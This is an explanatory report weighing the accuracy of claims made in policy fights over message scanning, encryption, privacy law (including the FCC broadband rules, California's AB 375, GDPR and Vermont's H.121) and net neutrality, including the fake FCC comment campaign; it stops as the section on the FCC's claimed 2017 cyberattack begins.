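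**Legal opinions.** Breyer accurately quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, as saying that detection must be targeted, but he leaves out that the same office wanted the permission renewed with better safeguards. In the EDPS's *Extension of interim rules to combat child sexual abuse online* (2026), the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said that "we must ensure no legal vacuum emerges". Breyer mocks warnings of a "legal gap" elsewhere on his page.

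Breyer also quotes a 2023 opinion in which the Council's lawyers wrote that detection orders carried a serious risk of violating the essence of the right to privacy. The opinion concerns mandatory orders under the permanent proposal, but Breyer uses it as evidence that a court might annul the voluntary permission. He does say which law the lawyers were discussing, so a careful reader can notice the switch.

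**Survivors.** The fourth claim was that the demand for scanning comes mainly from victims and civil society. Breyer shows that some survivors oppose scanning, including one who is suing Meta, and that a US group selling scanning software has lobbied for it. His reply that "actual survivors" are fighting the law goes too far, because survivors are divided, and one survivors' group, the Brave Movement, campaigned for the permanent regulation.

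Breyer is right on several of his main points, and the claims he answers deserved a reply. But he offers no evidence that any of those claims was disinformation rather than an honest mistake. His page is most useful as a list of documents to look up.

### Does "voluntary" remove the problem?

Supporters of the Council's position correctly emphasize that no company would have to scan, but users would have no say in their company's decision. Recital 8, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the July law, states that voluntary scanning interferes with the fundamental rights of all users of a service, and that such limits on privacy are lawful only if they are necessary and proportionate. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a French social app, currently scan voluntarily.

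Dreyer adds that the EU's highest court has accepted mass surveillance by states only under strict conditions, so the law lets private companies do something that governments probably could not. No court has yet decided whether this makes the law unlawful. Saying that scanning is "only voluntary" answers the complaint that the EU forces companies to scan, but not the complaint that companies scan people who aren't suspected of anything.

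Critics of the permanent regulation also argued that the word "voluntary" was misleading. The Council's 2025 text requires services to take reasonable steps to reduce risks, and lists voluntary scanning among the possible steps. EFF argued that this could push companies into scanning, but acknowledged that a court might read the list as optional. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a much less careful passage from the website Reclaim the Net, which stated flatly that the text "rewards or penalizes" services depending on whether they agree to scan. No clause in the Council's position set a penalty for declining to scan. Whether regulators would have treated refusal as a failure to reduce risk is disputed, as EFF acknowledged.

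### The Commission's ads

In September 2023, when several governments were still undecided about the permanent proposal, the Commission paid for ads on X promoting it in the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium and a few other countries. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, found the targeting settings in X's public ad records. The Commission had in effect chosen its audience by politics and religion, telling X not to show the ads to people interested in subjects that included Brexit, Marine Le Pen, the German party AfD and Christianity.

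The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint that November. It also objected to the ads' message, because they relied on the Commission's own opinion survey to suggest that most Europeans backed the plan. Critics said the survey told people about the benefits of detecting abuse and hardly anything about the harm to privacy. The rival polls on California's SB 1047 had the same weakness. A large majority will support catching child abusers, but that is little evidence of what they think about having their own messages scanned.

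On 13 December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor reprimanded the Commission for unlawfully processing sensitive personal data. It imposed no fine because the campaign had ended. The decision came almost fifteen months after the ads and dealt with the targeting, so the people who saw them never received a correction about public support. The EU has since adopted rules on political advertising that restrict this kind of targeting.

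### The FBI's locked phones

The FBI's best-known error was in the evidence it gave for a law. From 2017 its director, Christopher Wray, argued that encryption was blocking investigators even when they had a valid warrant, and that companies should have to build in a way to unlock devices. His main evidence was his claim that the FBI had been unable to open 7,775 phones and other devices in the 2017 fiscal year, more than half of those it tried. Wray repeated the figure in speeches and to Congress, and other officials used it too.

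On 22 May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which would make the published figure about four to eight times the true number. The FBI had kept its records in three databases and counted some phones more than once, which it blamed on programming errors.

There is no evidence that Wray knew the figure was wrong when he quoted it, and the FBI says it discovered the mistake about a month before the story appeared. It then added notes to the online copies of his speeches warning of the error. This is a better correction than most, because it appears where people find the claim. But the FBI also promised a new count, and two years later it had not published one. Even 1,000 phones that police cannot open in serious cases would be a real problem, but legislators had no reliable way of knowing how large the problem was, and nobody outside the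 FBI could check.

### Did Britain drop its scanning power?

Under Britain's Online Safety Bill, Ofcom, the communications regulator, could order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave the country rather than weaken their encryption.

On 6 September 2023, as the House of Lords was finishing its work on the bill, the minister Lord Parkinson said that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. News outlets that day presented this as a retreat, and some ran headlines saying that Britain had admitted defeat or dropped the plan to scan messages.

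The government had not removed the clause. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the next day that the bill was unchanged, and it became law in October with the power in section 121. The headlines about dropping the plan mischaracterized the government's position, and readers who believed them would have had no reason to object before the bill passed. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, welcomed the minister's statement but said she would have liked to see it in the law itself.

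Donelan's answer was accurate about the text but otherwise a little evasive. Parkinson had given companies an assurance they had wanted for months, and a court might consult his words if it found the clause ambiguous. But a later government could decide that scanning had become feasible and act on that without a new law from Parliament.

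## What false claims were made in the fights over privacy laws?

Privacy laws limit how companies may profit from people's data, so industry usually opposes them and consumer groups usually support them. Both sides have misdescribed these laws. In 2017, supporters of privacy rules raised almost $300,000 using a false claim.

### Could anyone buy a lawmaker's browsing history?

In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which then regulated broadband providers much as it regulated telephone companies, adopted privacy rules for them. The rules would have required providers to ask customers before selling sensitive information such as browsing history, take reasonable care of that information, and tell customers quickly if someone stole it. Few of the rules had taken effect when Congress cancelled them under the Congressional Review Act, which also stops an agency from issuing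 a similar rule later. The Senate voted 50–48 on 23 March 2017 and the House 215–205 on 28 March, according to National Journal's *S.J.Res 34 Passes Congress* (2017). President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April.

The day before the House vote, Max Temkin, creator of the card game Cards Against Humanity, promised on Twitter to buy and publish the browsing history of every member of Congress if the resolution passed, Snopes (2017) reported. Adam McElhaney, an engineer, and the actor Misha Collins started crowdfunding campaigns to buy such histories. Collins wrote that almost any detail about the members who had voted for repeal was fair game, adding, "It says so right in the resolution". The resolution's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of a Rule* (2017), is a single sentence that disapproves the FCC rule, gives it "no force or effect",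 and does not mention selling data.

Nobody was offering the histories for sale, either. Techdirt's *No, You Can't Buy Congress's Internet Data, Or Anyone Else's* explained the day after the House vote that when internet companies "sell your data," they normally sell the chance to show an ad to a certain type of person. When someone opens a web page, the site offers its ad space in an automated auction, sometimes with a few facts about the visitor, such as that he lives in Texas and has been reading about board games. The winning bidder's ad then appears on the page. The advertiser never learns the visitor's name, so McElhaney could not have ordered a file under a senator's name.

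Section 222 of the Communications Act, which restricts how telecommunications carriers use information about individual customers, was another obstacle, and it remained in force after the repeal of the FCC's rules. It covered broadband providers because the FCC had reclassified them as carriers in 2015, although Computerworld's *Politicians' web browsing history targeted after privacy vote* doubted this on the grounds that they "technically aren't telecom providers". According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional Review Act*, it was unclear what the section required of them. A provider that sold a named senator's history would probably have broken the law, but no rule explicitly prohibited the sale.

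Supporters of the repeal also overstated their case. Marsha Blackburn, then a member of the House, presented a disputed reading of the law as settled when she called it a "myth" that the repeal would leave a gap. She argued that the FCC could still use section 222 case by case. Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, replied by entering into the record an earlier dissent by Ajit Pai, by then the FCC's chairman. Doyle took it to mean that section 222 could not protect personal information. Pai had argued only that the FCC could not punish companies for breaching a duty it had never set out in advance. This still weakened Blackburn's case, since Congress was cancelling the rules that set the duty out. But Pai had also told senators that month that carriers would keep their obligations under section 222.

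The providers chose their words more carefully. Comcast promised not to sell customers' "individual web browsing history", according to Reuters' *Comcast Promises It Won't Sell Customer Internet Browsing Data* (2017). That promise left it free to sell advertising based on the history. The big providers also claimed that nothing had changed, which Fortune (2017) judged technically correct because the rules had not yet taken effect. But customers had lost a protection that was about to start, and the FCC could not easily restore it.

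McElhaney raised over $200,000 and Collins just under $90,000, but neither obtained any data. According to Techdirt's *Sketchy Bogus Crowdfunding Campaigns To 'Buy' Congress's Private Web Browsing*, McElhaney then said he had always meant to get records from congressional offices through the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to Congress. He had sent about 80 requests and received three replies, all from Blackburn's offices, saying they did not have the data. He offered refunds and gave the proceeds to EFF, while Collins divided his between EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union. EFF publicly thanked both men without mentioning that nobody could have bought the histories.

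### Would California's broadband bill have brought pop-ups and helped extremists?

Ed Chau, a Democrat in the California Assembly, tried to restore the cancelled rules at state level with AB 375. The Assembly had passed a bill with that number 77–0 in May 2017, but Chau replaced its contents in the Senate, so the vote is not evidence of support for broadband privacy. The new version required broadband providers to get customers' permission before making money from sensitive information, including health and financial data, location and browsing history.

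On 12 September, three days before the Senate was due to vote, senators received a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, *AB 375 (Chau) Internet Service Providers* (2017), which listed 36 other organizations, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. Google and Facebook did not sign it, but their trade group, the Internet Association, did. Its main claims were that under the bill customers would face recurring pop-ups, that the pop-ups would numb them to warnings and so help hackers, and that providers could no longer use the information they relied on to stop cyberattacks.

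The cyberattack claim misdescribed AB 375. EFF, which supported the bill, quoted a clause that let providers use customer information to protect themselves, their users and other providers from "fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful use of the service". But EFF overstated its case when it replied that the bill would have "no impact" on security work, because EFF also said that providers would have to remove identifying details before sharing data with one another.

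EFF called the pop-up claim a lie, but it was a forecast. Although the bill did not mention pop-ups, companies would have needed some way to ask for permission, and European websites were already showing visitors cookie notices. The comparison with European websites is limited because a person visits hundreds of websites but has only one or two broadband providers. EFF argued that a provider could not keep asking a customer who had refused, although it would have to ask again if it changed its terms. The prediction that pop-ups would recur was therefore the weakest part of the claim.

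Online ads repeated the warnings about pop-ups and hackers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *False Ads Attempt to Sway Vote Against California's Broadband Internet Privacy Act* (2017) complained that the ads were anonymous and exploited fears about the recent data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The ads linked to a page asking readers to call their legislator and oppose the bill, according to Next TV's *ISPs, Edge United Against California Privacy Bill*.

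The claim about extremists appeared in two unsigned documents that lobbyists handed to senators. One stated that a provider could not tell the police about a threat to commit a terrorist attack, except to protect itself, its users or other providers. The other came a month after the white supremacist violence in Charlottesville and made the same claim about a "rightwing extremist" threatening the public.

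EFF later wrote in an article that there was "absolutely nothing true" in the second document. But EFF wrongly said that providers could disclose information about "any" unlawful use of the service, leaving out the words that limited the exception to protecting providers and their users. The lobbyists had described that exception more accurately, though they ignored another clause that allowed any disclosure "otherwise required or authorized by law". Federal law already lets providers give the police information in an emergency, so the claim that providers would have to stay silent about a planned attack was a mischaracterization.

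The opponents' letter also said that the bill did not make clear which businesses it covered. According to EFF, the definition came almost word for word from FCC rules, and Chau had expressly excluded coffee shops, bookstores and airlines that offer internet access to customers. The Chamber had a better complaint about procedure, which was that the bill's last two versions had received no hearing in a policy committee. The dates in LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) support this. Tom Wheeler, the FCC chairman who had written the federal rules, read the final text and told Chau that it would restore the protections Congress had removed.

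On 15 September the Senate voted 24–11 to take the bill out of committee. The next day it went to the inactive file at the request of Senator Mike McGuire, without a vote on the bill itself. EFF believed that the lobbyists had "bamboozled" legislators. But the 24 senators voted after the letter and most of the ads had appeared, and the bill needed only 21 votes to pass in the 40-member chamber. Some may have supported the procedural step without intending to support the bill.

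### How AB 375 became a different law

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, began to worry about privacy after a Google engineer told him how much the company knew about people. He spent nearly $3.5 million to put a privacy law before California's voters, according to CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018). He first filed the measure on 1 September 2017, two weeks before the broadband bill stalled, so it was not a response to that defeat.

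The ballot measure would have let consumers sue for $1,000 per violation, which was the provision companies feared most. It would also have been harder to change than a statute, because amending it would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature. Mactaggart had until 28 June 2018 to withdraw the measure, and lawmakers negotiated with him and the companies on a statute to replace it.

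On 21 June senators took AB 375 off the inactive file and replaced its text with the new law, probably because using a bill that had already been through the early stages saved time. Spirion's *January 1, 2020 Operative Date* reproduces the clause that made the law conditional on Mactaggart withdrawing his measure. Both houses passed the bill without opposition on the last possible day, the governor signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure. Jay Obernolte, then a Republican in the Assembly and later a supporter of the moratorium on state AI laws, argued that the bill was better than having voters decide on a measure that critics thought was badly drafted.

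| | AB 375, September 2017 | AB 375, June 2018 (California Consumer Privacy Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Broadband providers | Businesses with $25 million in yearly revenue, data on 50,000 people, households or devices, or half their revenue from selling data |
| Consumer's choice | The provider had to ask first | The consumer has to object to a sale, except for children under 16 |
| Final votes | None | Senate 36–0, Assembly 73–0 |

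Anyone who looks up AB 375 today finds the second law, but the warnings about pop-ups were about the first. Supporters disagreed about the second law too. Mary Stone Ross, who helped write the ballot measure, complained in *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature?*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that AB 375 had "a very traditional definition" of selling data and so missed companies that merely shared it. The definition was broader than she said, because it included disclosing data for anything of value, not only money. She was right that the ballot measure had gone further, and that consumers had lost most of their power to sue, because the negotiators limited lawsuits to data breaches and left the rest of the enforcement to the state's Attorney General.

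### What did people get wrong about Europe's GDPR?

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and gave organizations until 25 May 2018 to comply. False claims that circulated in 2017 came too late to affect the vote but could still affect how organizations prepared.

Elizabeth Denham, who ran Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began a series of articles on these claims in August 2017. Ropes & Gray's *ICO goes myth busting* (2017) quotes her examples, including the claims that dentists could no longer call patients to remind them of appointments, that fines would put cleaners and gardeners out of business, and that organizations had to report every data breach.

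The dentist claim rested on the belief that an organization needs a person's consent for everything it does with their data. Consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR. Another is "legitimate interests", which allows ordinary uses that people would expect and that do not override their rights. Denham made this point in *Consent is not the 'silver bullet' for GDPR compliance* (2017). The claim about breaches was also wrong, because an organization does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk.

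A charity that wrongly thought it needed fresh consent might email everyone on its mailing list, hear back from a small fraction, and delete the rest. Many organizations sent such emails in May 2018, and lawyers pointed out that a good number of them had not needed to. Flood (2018), in *ICO warns UK organisations not to see GDPR as 'another Y2K'*, reported Denham's view that misunderstandings were causing confusion and delay in boardrooms. Neither Denham nor the ICO measured how many organizations had acted on a false claim.

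Denham also blamed people who profited from fear. The ICO's *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution* (2017) described some of the scaremongering as seemingly "commercially driven". That is plausible because consultants were selling compliance services, but the article named no company.

Organizations were right that the law had become much more dangerous to break, because the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Denham's answer was partly a promise that fines would remain a last resort, and the ICO's record supported her. Kingsley Napley (2018), a law firm, noted that only 16 of the 17,300 cases the ICO concluded in 2016/17 had ended in a fine. But in October 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million. Her assurance that "This law is not about fines" held for cleaners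 and gardeners but would have been poor advice to an airline. The ICO's third "myth", that the GDPR was an unnecessary burden, was an opinion and did not belong on a list of false claims.

### Whom could Vermonters have sued?

In 2024 the Vermont Legislature passed H.121, a privacy bill that would have let consumers sue some companies themselves (a "private right of action"). According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Veto in Vermont* (2024), consumers could have sued only data brokers, which trade in personal information, and large data holders that handled sensitive data. A large data holder was a business that processed the data of 100,000 Vermont residents a year, or about 15% of the state's population, so an ordinary local shop would have fallen far below the threshold.

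Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 13 June. In his letter, quoted in Syrenis' *Vermont Privacy Law Vetoed*, he acknowledged that the right to sue was "narrow in its impact" but objected that it was causing "significant fear and concern among many small businesses". He could have told small businesses that they were not at risk, but instead he counted their fear against the bill.

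It is harder to establish who made small businesses afraid of being sued. Advertising groups asked Scott for a veto, arguing that private lawsuits would benefit "opportunistic trial lawyers", according to MediaPost's *Vermont Senate Fails To Override Governor's Veto Of Privacy Bill*. That forecast does not state that small businesses would be sued. Monique Priestley, the bill's sponsor, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a "massive lobbying campaign" had killed the bill. She had earlier invited legislators from several other states to testify about similar pressure. Her accusation may well be right, but it doesn't identify who told small businesses that they could be sued, or what they heard.

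Scott also wrote that the right to sue would make Vermont a "national outlier" and more hostile to many businesses than any other state. He had a point about general privacy laws, since California allowed private lawsuits only over data breaches. But Illinois had let people sue over the misuse of their fingerprints and face scans since 2008, at great expense to some companies. The next day Charity Clark, the state's Attorney General, published a reply to what she called "misstatements and misunderstandings" in the veto. She wrote that Vermont consumers already had a private right of action, and complained that the governor's staff had been almost entirely absent while others worked on the bill (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2024).

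Scott's separate objection was that the bill's broad definitions would burden small and mid-sized businesses. This objection concerned the bill's ordinary duties, which applied more widely than the right to sue, and it did not depend on misreading the bill. He also objected to the rules on the design of online services for children. The House voted 128–17 to override his veto, but the Senate voted 14–15, short of the 20 votes needed, according to *Vermont Senate Fails to Override Vermont Data Privacy Act Veto* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that supported the bill. Scott's letter made three objections, and the vote does not show which of them persuaded senators.

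### What would the SECURE Data Act override?

The right to sue is also at issue in the latest federal privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). The bill would set one national standard for consumer privacy, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it on 3 June.

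Descriptions of the bill's preemption clause already differ. IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* says the bill would override comprehensive state privacy laws, of which there are at least 20. A report carried by ArcaMax says it would override all state laws "related to the bill's provisions". The second description could cover many more laws, such as a state law that deals only with fingerprints or data brokers. Courts have often read "related to" broadly in other federal statutes, so lawyers who warn that narrower state laws are at risk have a serious argument. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, also calls the preemption broad and a departure from earlier bipartisan bills.

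How far the bill overrides state laws also determines what happens to private lawsuits. Supporters, including Citizens Against Government Waste in *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*, correctly state that the bill contains no private right of action. A reader could take this to mean that the bill leaves existing rights to sue unchanged, but people in California and Illinois could lose theirs if it overrides those states' laws. Democrats want a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and many also want individuals to be able to sue. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the bill "protects corporations and their bottom line, not people's privacy", which is an opinion about its balance that can't be checked against the text.

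S&P Global described the bill as creating a framework similar to European data protection law, but the similarity is limited. The GDPR lets individuals take companies to court, and it requires companies to assess risky uses of data in advance and, in some cases, to appoint a data protection officer. IAPP reported that the bill's first draft contained none of these provisions.

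## What was true and false in the net neutrality fight?

The broadband privacy rules that Congress cancelled in 2017 depended on the FCC's 2015 decision to regulate internet providers as common carriers under Title II of the Communications Act. The FCC made that decision mainly to protect net neutrality, the principle that a provider should carry all lawful content without blocking it, slowing it down or charging websites for faster delivery. Because the net neutrality rules took effect and were later removed, some of the forecasts about them can be compared with what followed.

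### The rules, the repeal and the court ruling

The Communications Act puts services into two categories. A company that offers a "telecommunications service" is a common carrier, like a telephone company, and must treat customers fairly and charge reasonable rates. The FCC has much less power over an "information service". According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington has held that the FCC cannot impose net neutrality rules on broadband unless broadband counts as a telecommunications service.

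In 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority classified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes. In December 2017 a Republican majority under Ajit Pai voted to reverse the classification, and the rules ended on 11 June 2018. *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) left providers with a duty to disclose their practices. In April 2024 a new Democratic majority restored the rules in *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2024).

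The Washington court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal because a doctrine called *Chevron* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, interpreted the law for itself and struck down the 2024 order. It held in *In re* (2025) that broadband is an information service because providers give customers the capability to acquire, store and use information, rather than merely transmitting data. Advocacy groups announced that August that they would not appeal.

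The 2024 order never took effect, because the Sixth Circuit had suspended it while the case went on. The law firm Perkins Coie pointed out that the ruling therefore preserved the status quo. *FCC's 'Net Neutrality' Rules Struck Down* (James, 2025), a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Education Week, ran under a headline asking whether schools might now get slower internet, but the ruling removed no protection that schools had at the time.

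### Would the government have set internet prices?

On 10 November 2014 President Obama urged the FCC to use Title II. Senator Ted Cruz called the plan "Obamacare for the Internet", a slogan nobody can check. He also wrote on Facebook that it put the government "in charge of determining Internet pricing", terms of service, and the types of products companies could offer. *Ted Cruz*, a PolitiFact check (Carroll, 2014), rated the Facebook claim Half True.

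Title II does let the FCC "determine and prescribe" charges. In practice, a company sets its own prices, and the FCC can intervene if they are unreasonable. But Obama had asked the FCC to forbear from regulating rates, which means formally declining to apply that part of the law, so Cruz mischaracterized the proposal. Brent Skorup, a George Mason University researcher who opposed net neutrality rules, thought Cruz's statement was fair because Title II grants the power, but he agreed that any price regulation would be short-lived. Cruz could accurately have warned that a later FCC might cancel the forbearance. The FCC did forbear in 2015 and again in 2024, as even the Sixth Circuit acknowledged while calling the 2024 regime "heavy-handed".

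Cruz was closer to the truth about products. A ban on paid fast lanes stops companies from selling something they otherwise could, but that is far less control than having officials design internet packages.

Pai, then a commissioner in the minority, similarly charged in his dissent from the 2015 order that it would let the FCC decide which service plans Americans could buy. The office of Mignon Clyburn, a Democratic commissioner, answered "False" in the FCC's *Debunking Chairman Pai's Claims about Net Neutrality*, and wrote that the order contained "no service plan determinations". The FCC never cancelled a plan, but the order let it act against harmful plans that exempted some apps from a customer's data limit, a practice called zero-rating. In the last weeks of the Obama administration, the FCC criticized AT&T and Verizon for exempting their own video services, and Pai ended the investigation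 soon after he became chairman. The Associated Press concluded, in a check published as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Fact Check*, that the agency might well have acted if Democrats had stayed in charge.

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, called the 2015 rules "essentially a massive tax increase" ten days before the vote, when the public could not yet read them. Federal law banned new taxes on internet access but not fees, which look the same on a bill. *Effect of net neutrality rules on taxes is uncertain* (Carroll, 2015) found that estimates of the yearly cost ranged from nothing to $11 billion. The highest came from the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, which assumed that states would extend every telephone fee to broadband. An FCC spokesperson replied that the policy "does not raise taxes or fees. Period", which was also too confident, because the FCC could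 not stop states from adding fees. The order itself put off any federal fee on broadband.

### Did investment fall because of Title II?

Pai's main case for the repeal was economic. In a speech reported by MediaPost, he said that Title II had brought "the first-ever decline in broadband investment outside of a recession". An FCC representative told Consumerist (2017) that the data came from USTelecom, a trade group then lobbying against the rules. By the end of 2017, the FCC had written in its fact sheet on the draft repeal, *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017), that investment had fallen two years in a row. In a myth-and-fact sheet, the FCC's *Internet Regulation*, Pai's office put the fall at 5.6%, or $3.6 billion, among the 12 largest providers.

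The words "first-ever" were wrong even on USTelecom's figures. Michael Horney of the Free State Foundation, a free-market group, used the same series and wrote in a passage published by Techdirt that spending in 2003 was at its lowest since 1996. Spending must therefore have fallen between 2002 and 2003, after the last recession had ended in November 2001.

Whether investment fell after 2014 depends on the comparison. The 5.6% figure matches a study by Hal Singer, an economist who had also helped produce the $11 billion fee estimate. He told the Center for Public Integrity (2018) that the study had no outside funding, but that he had done a fair amount of work for USTelecom. Free Press, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, found an increase.

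| Companies and years | Who made the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All providers, 2014 and 2015 | USTelecom | Down from $77 billion to $76 billion |
| Largest providers, 2014 and 2016 | Singer | Down 5.6% |
| Sixteen large providers, 2014 and 2016 | Horney | Down 2.46% |
| All providers in 2015 and 2016, against a trend starting in 2003 | Horney | $5.6 billion below the trend |
| Publicly traded providers, 2013–14 and 2015–16 | Free Press | Up 5.3% |
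| All US telecommunications firms, 2014 and 2015 | Free Press, from Census Bureau data | Up 0.6% |

ITIF (2017), a technology think tank, found it odd that Free Press and Singer disagreed when they used more or less the same data. Different base years can produce such a disagreement. Suppose an industry spends $50 billion in 2013, then $60 billion, $59 billion and $57 billion in the next three years. Spending in 2016 is 5% lower than in 2014, but the total for 2015 and 2016 is $116 billion, 5.5% higher than the $110 billion total for 2013 and 2014. Singer used 2014 alone as the base, which has the advantage of being the last full year before the rules, but spending in a single year can be unusually high.

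A bigger problem with Horney's trend line was that it started at the bottom of the dot-com slump, so it rose steeply and predicted high spending for 2015 and 2016. His $5.6 billion was the gap between actual spending and that line, but the Center for Public Integrity reported it as a decline.

Sprint's spending rose sharply in 2015 because it was buying phones to lease to its customers. USTelecom and Singer reasonably excluded those phones, since a leased phone adds nothing to a network, but Free Press objected that USTelecom still counted the television boxes that cable companies lease. AT&T bought the satellite company DirecTV the same year, and USTelecom subtracted about $2 billion so that the purchase would not look like new investment. Some adjustment was necessary, but the amount was an estimate. Adding DirecTV's spending to AT&T's 2014 total instead would have avoided guessing what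 the two companies would have spent apart.

Counting companies instead of dollars gives yet another answer. Free Press (2018) calculated that twice as many providers had raised spending as had cut it. That count gives a small cable company the same weight as AT&T, whose wireless cuts could exceed the combined increases at several smaller firms.

None of these figures is adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them reduces Free Press's increase to roughly 3% or 4% and makes Singer's decrease about 7%. The Census figure remains a small increase if adjusted for consumer prices, which barely moved in 2015, but becomes a small decrease if adjusted for prices across the whole economy, which rose about 1%. General inflation may also be the wrong adjustment, because network equipment was getting cheaper, so companies could build more while spending less.

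Even an undisputed fall in investment would not show that Title II caused it. AT&T had forecast in 2012 that its spending would rise for up to three years and then drop once a big project ended. Pai also blamed the rules for slower construction. New wired broadband reached only 13.5 million people between 2014 and 2016, compared with 29.9 million in the previous two years. The Center for Public Integrity found that companies were running out of customers who were easy to reach. The areas they reached for the first time had an average of 4,467 people per square mile in the earlier period and 1,593 in the later one. Federal grants for rural networks had also dropped sharply.

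Singer himself told the Center for Public Integrity that it was "hard to say" whether the rules had caused the drop he had measured. Free Press also treated a change in investment after the rules as their effect, but in their favor. Its main report, *It's Working* (Turner 2017), called the 2015 order "an absolute success" because investment had risen afterwards. In 2018 Horney calculated that capital spending had grown 14% during 2017, and he attributed the growth to companies' hopes of repeal. Title II was still in force throughout 2017, so Free Press could have claimed the same growth for the rules.

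### Would repeal have ended the internet?

In October 2017 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, tweeted a picture of mobile packages sold by the Portuguese company MEO, grouped into categories such as social media, video and music. He presented it as what happens in a country without net neutrality. But EU net neutrality rules had applied in Portugal since 2016. The packages were also optional. For a few euros a month, customers got extra data for certain apps, and they could still visit any other site on their ordinary allowance.

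The picture did illustrate a real complaint about zero-rating, that it favors big apps over new ones. But American companies already sold plans with a similar effect while the 2015 rules were in force, so the picture was poor evidence of what repeal would bring.

Other warnings were forecasts. In February 2018 the Senate Democrats' Twitter account said that without net neutrality people would get the internet "one word at a time", which didn't happen. Three years later HotHardware's *Broadband Providers Funded Secret Campaign To Derail Net Neutrality Rules*, which was unsympathetic to the providers, conceded that some of the worst fears had not come true.

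Supporters were right that repeal made it legal under the FCC's rules for a provider to block or slow a site as long as it disclosed this. Pai's office overstated its case when it wrote of blocked websites and extra charges for content, "This didn't happen before". As the Associated Press noted, Comcast had blocked or delayed BitTorrent file-sharing in 2007, and AT&T had kept internet calling services such as Skype off its cellular network for iPhone users until 2009. These cases involved apps rather than websites, and Pai's wording didn't mention apps. In 2011 the cheapest plan from the mobile company MetroPCS included YouTube but no other video, and customers had to pay more for other options. The FCC attributed this to a slow network.

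Carr (2024), a Republican who now chairs the FCC, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* that the American internet had "thrived" without Title II regulation. His description of the years after 2018 is fair, but those years are a weak test of what providers would do with no rules, because several states passed their own laws and the companies had promised not to block sites. Any provider that broke its promise would also have strengthened the case for restoring Title II.

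### Who wrote the 22 million comments?

The FCC received more than 22 million public comments on the repeal, and nearly 18 million of them were fake. New York's investigation found that Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments and half a million fake letters to Congress (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). A 19-year-old Californian had submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favor of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million on that side, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). So the fake comments for net neutrality slightly outnumbered those against it.

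HuffPost reported that the fake comments for net neutrality used names and addresses generated by software, while the industry campaign used those of real people without their consent. One was Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years before the FCC received a comment in his name supporting the repeal of net neutrality, according to Law & Crime.

The campaign's organizers had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. Most of the comments were supposed to come from "co-registration". Someone signing up for discounted children's movies or a free trial of a male enhancement product would see an invitation to oppose net neutrality next to the offer. The lead generator would record who agreed and submit a comment in each person's name. Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people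 had agreed.

One small advertising company, hired through two other firms, reported that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to submit comments to the FCC. None of them had agreed, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. The company took about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach that someone had posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied a year earlier for comments on a different FCC proposal.

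Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew about the fraud, and did not conclude that they had broken New York law, though three of the lead generators later paid penalties. HotHardware's reference to "illegal meddling" by the largest providers therefore went beyond the findings. But the campaign's organizers had ignored several red flags, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. They had also deliberately hidden the industry's role to give Pai what a planning document called "volume and intellectual cover", so the campaign would have been astroturfing even if every signature had been genuine.

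### The cyberattack that didn't happen

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver used his HBO show to ask viewers to send the FCC comments supporting net neutrality, and the agency's comment system broke down. David Bray, the FCC's chief information officer, blamed "deliberate attempts by external actors" to overload it. In June, Pai wrote to Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz that a "cyber-based attack" had disrupted the system. Answers attached to the letter, which Pai attributed to Bray, described automated bots and an analysis of the system's logs.

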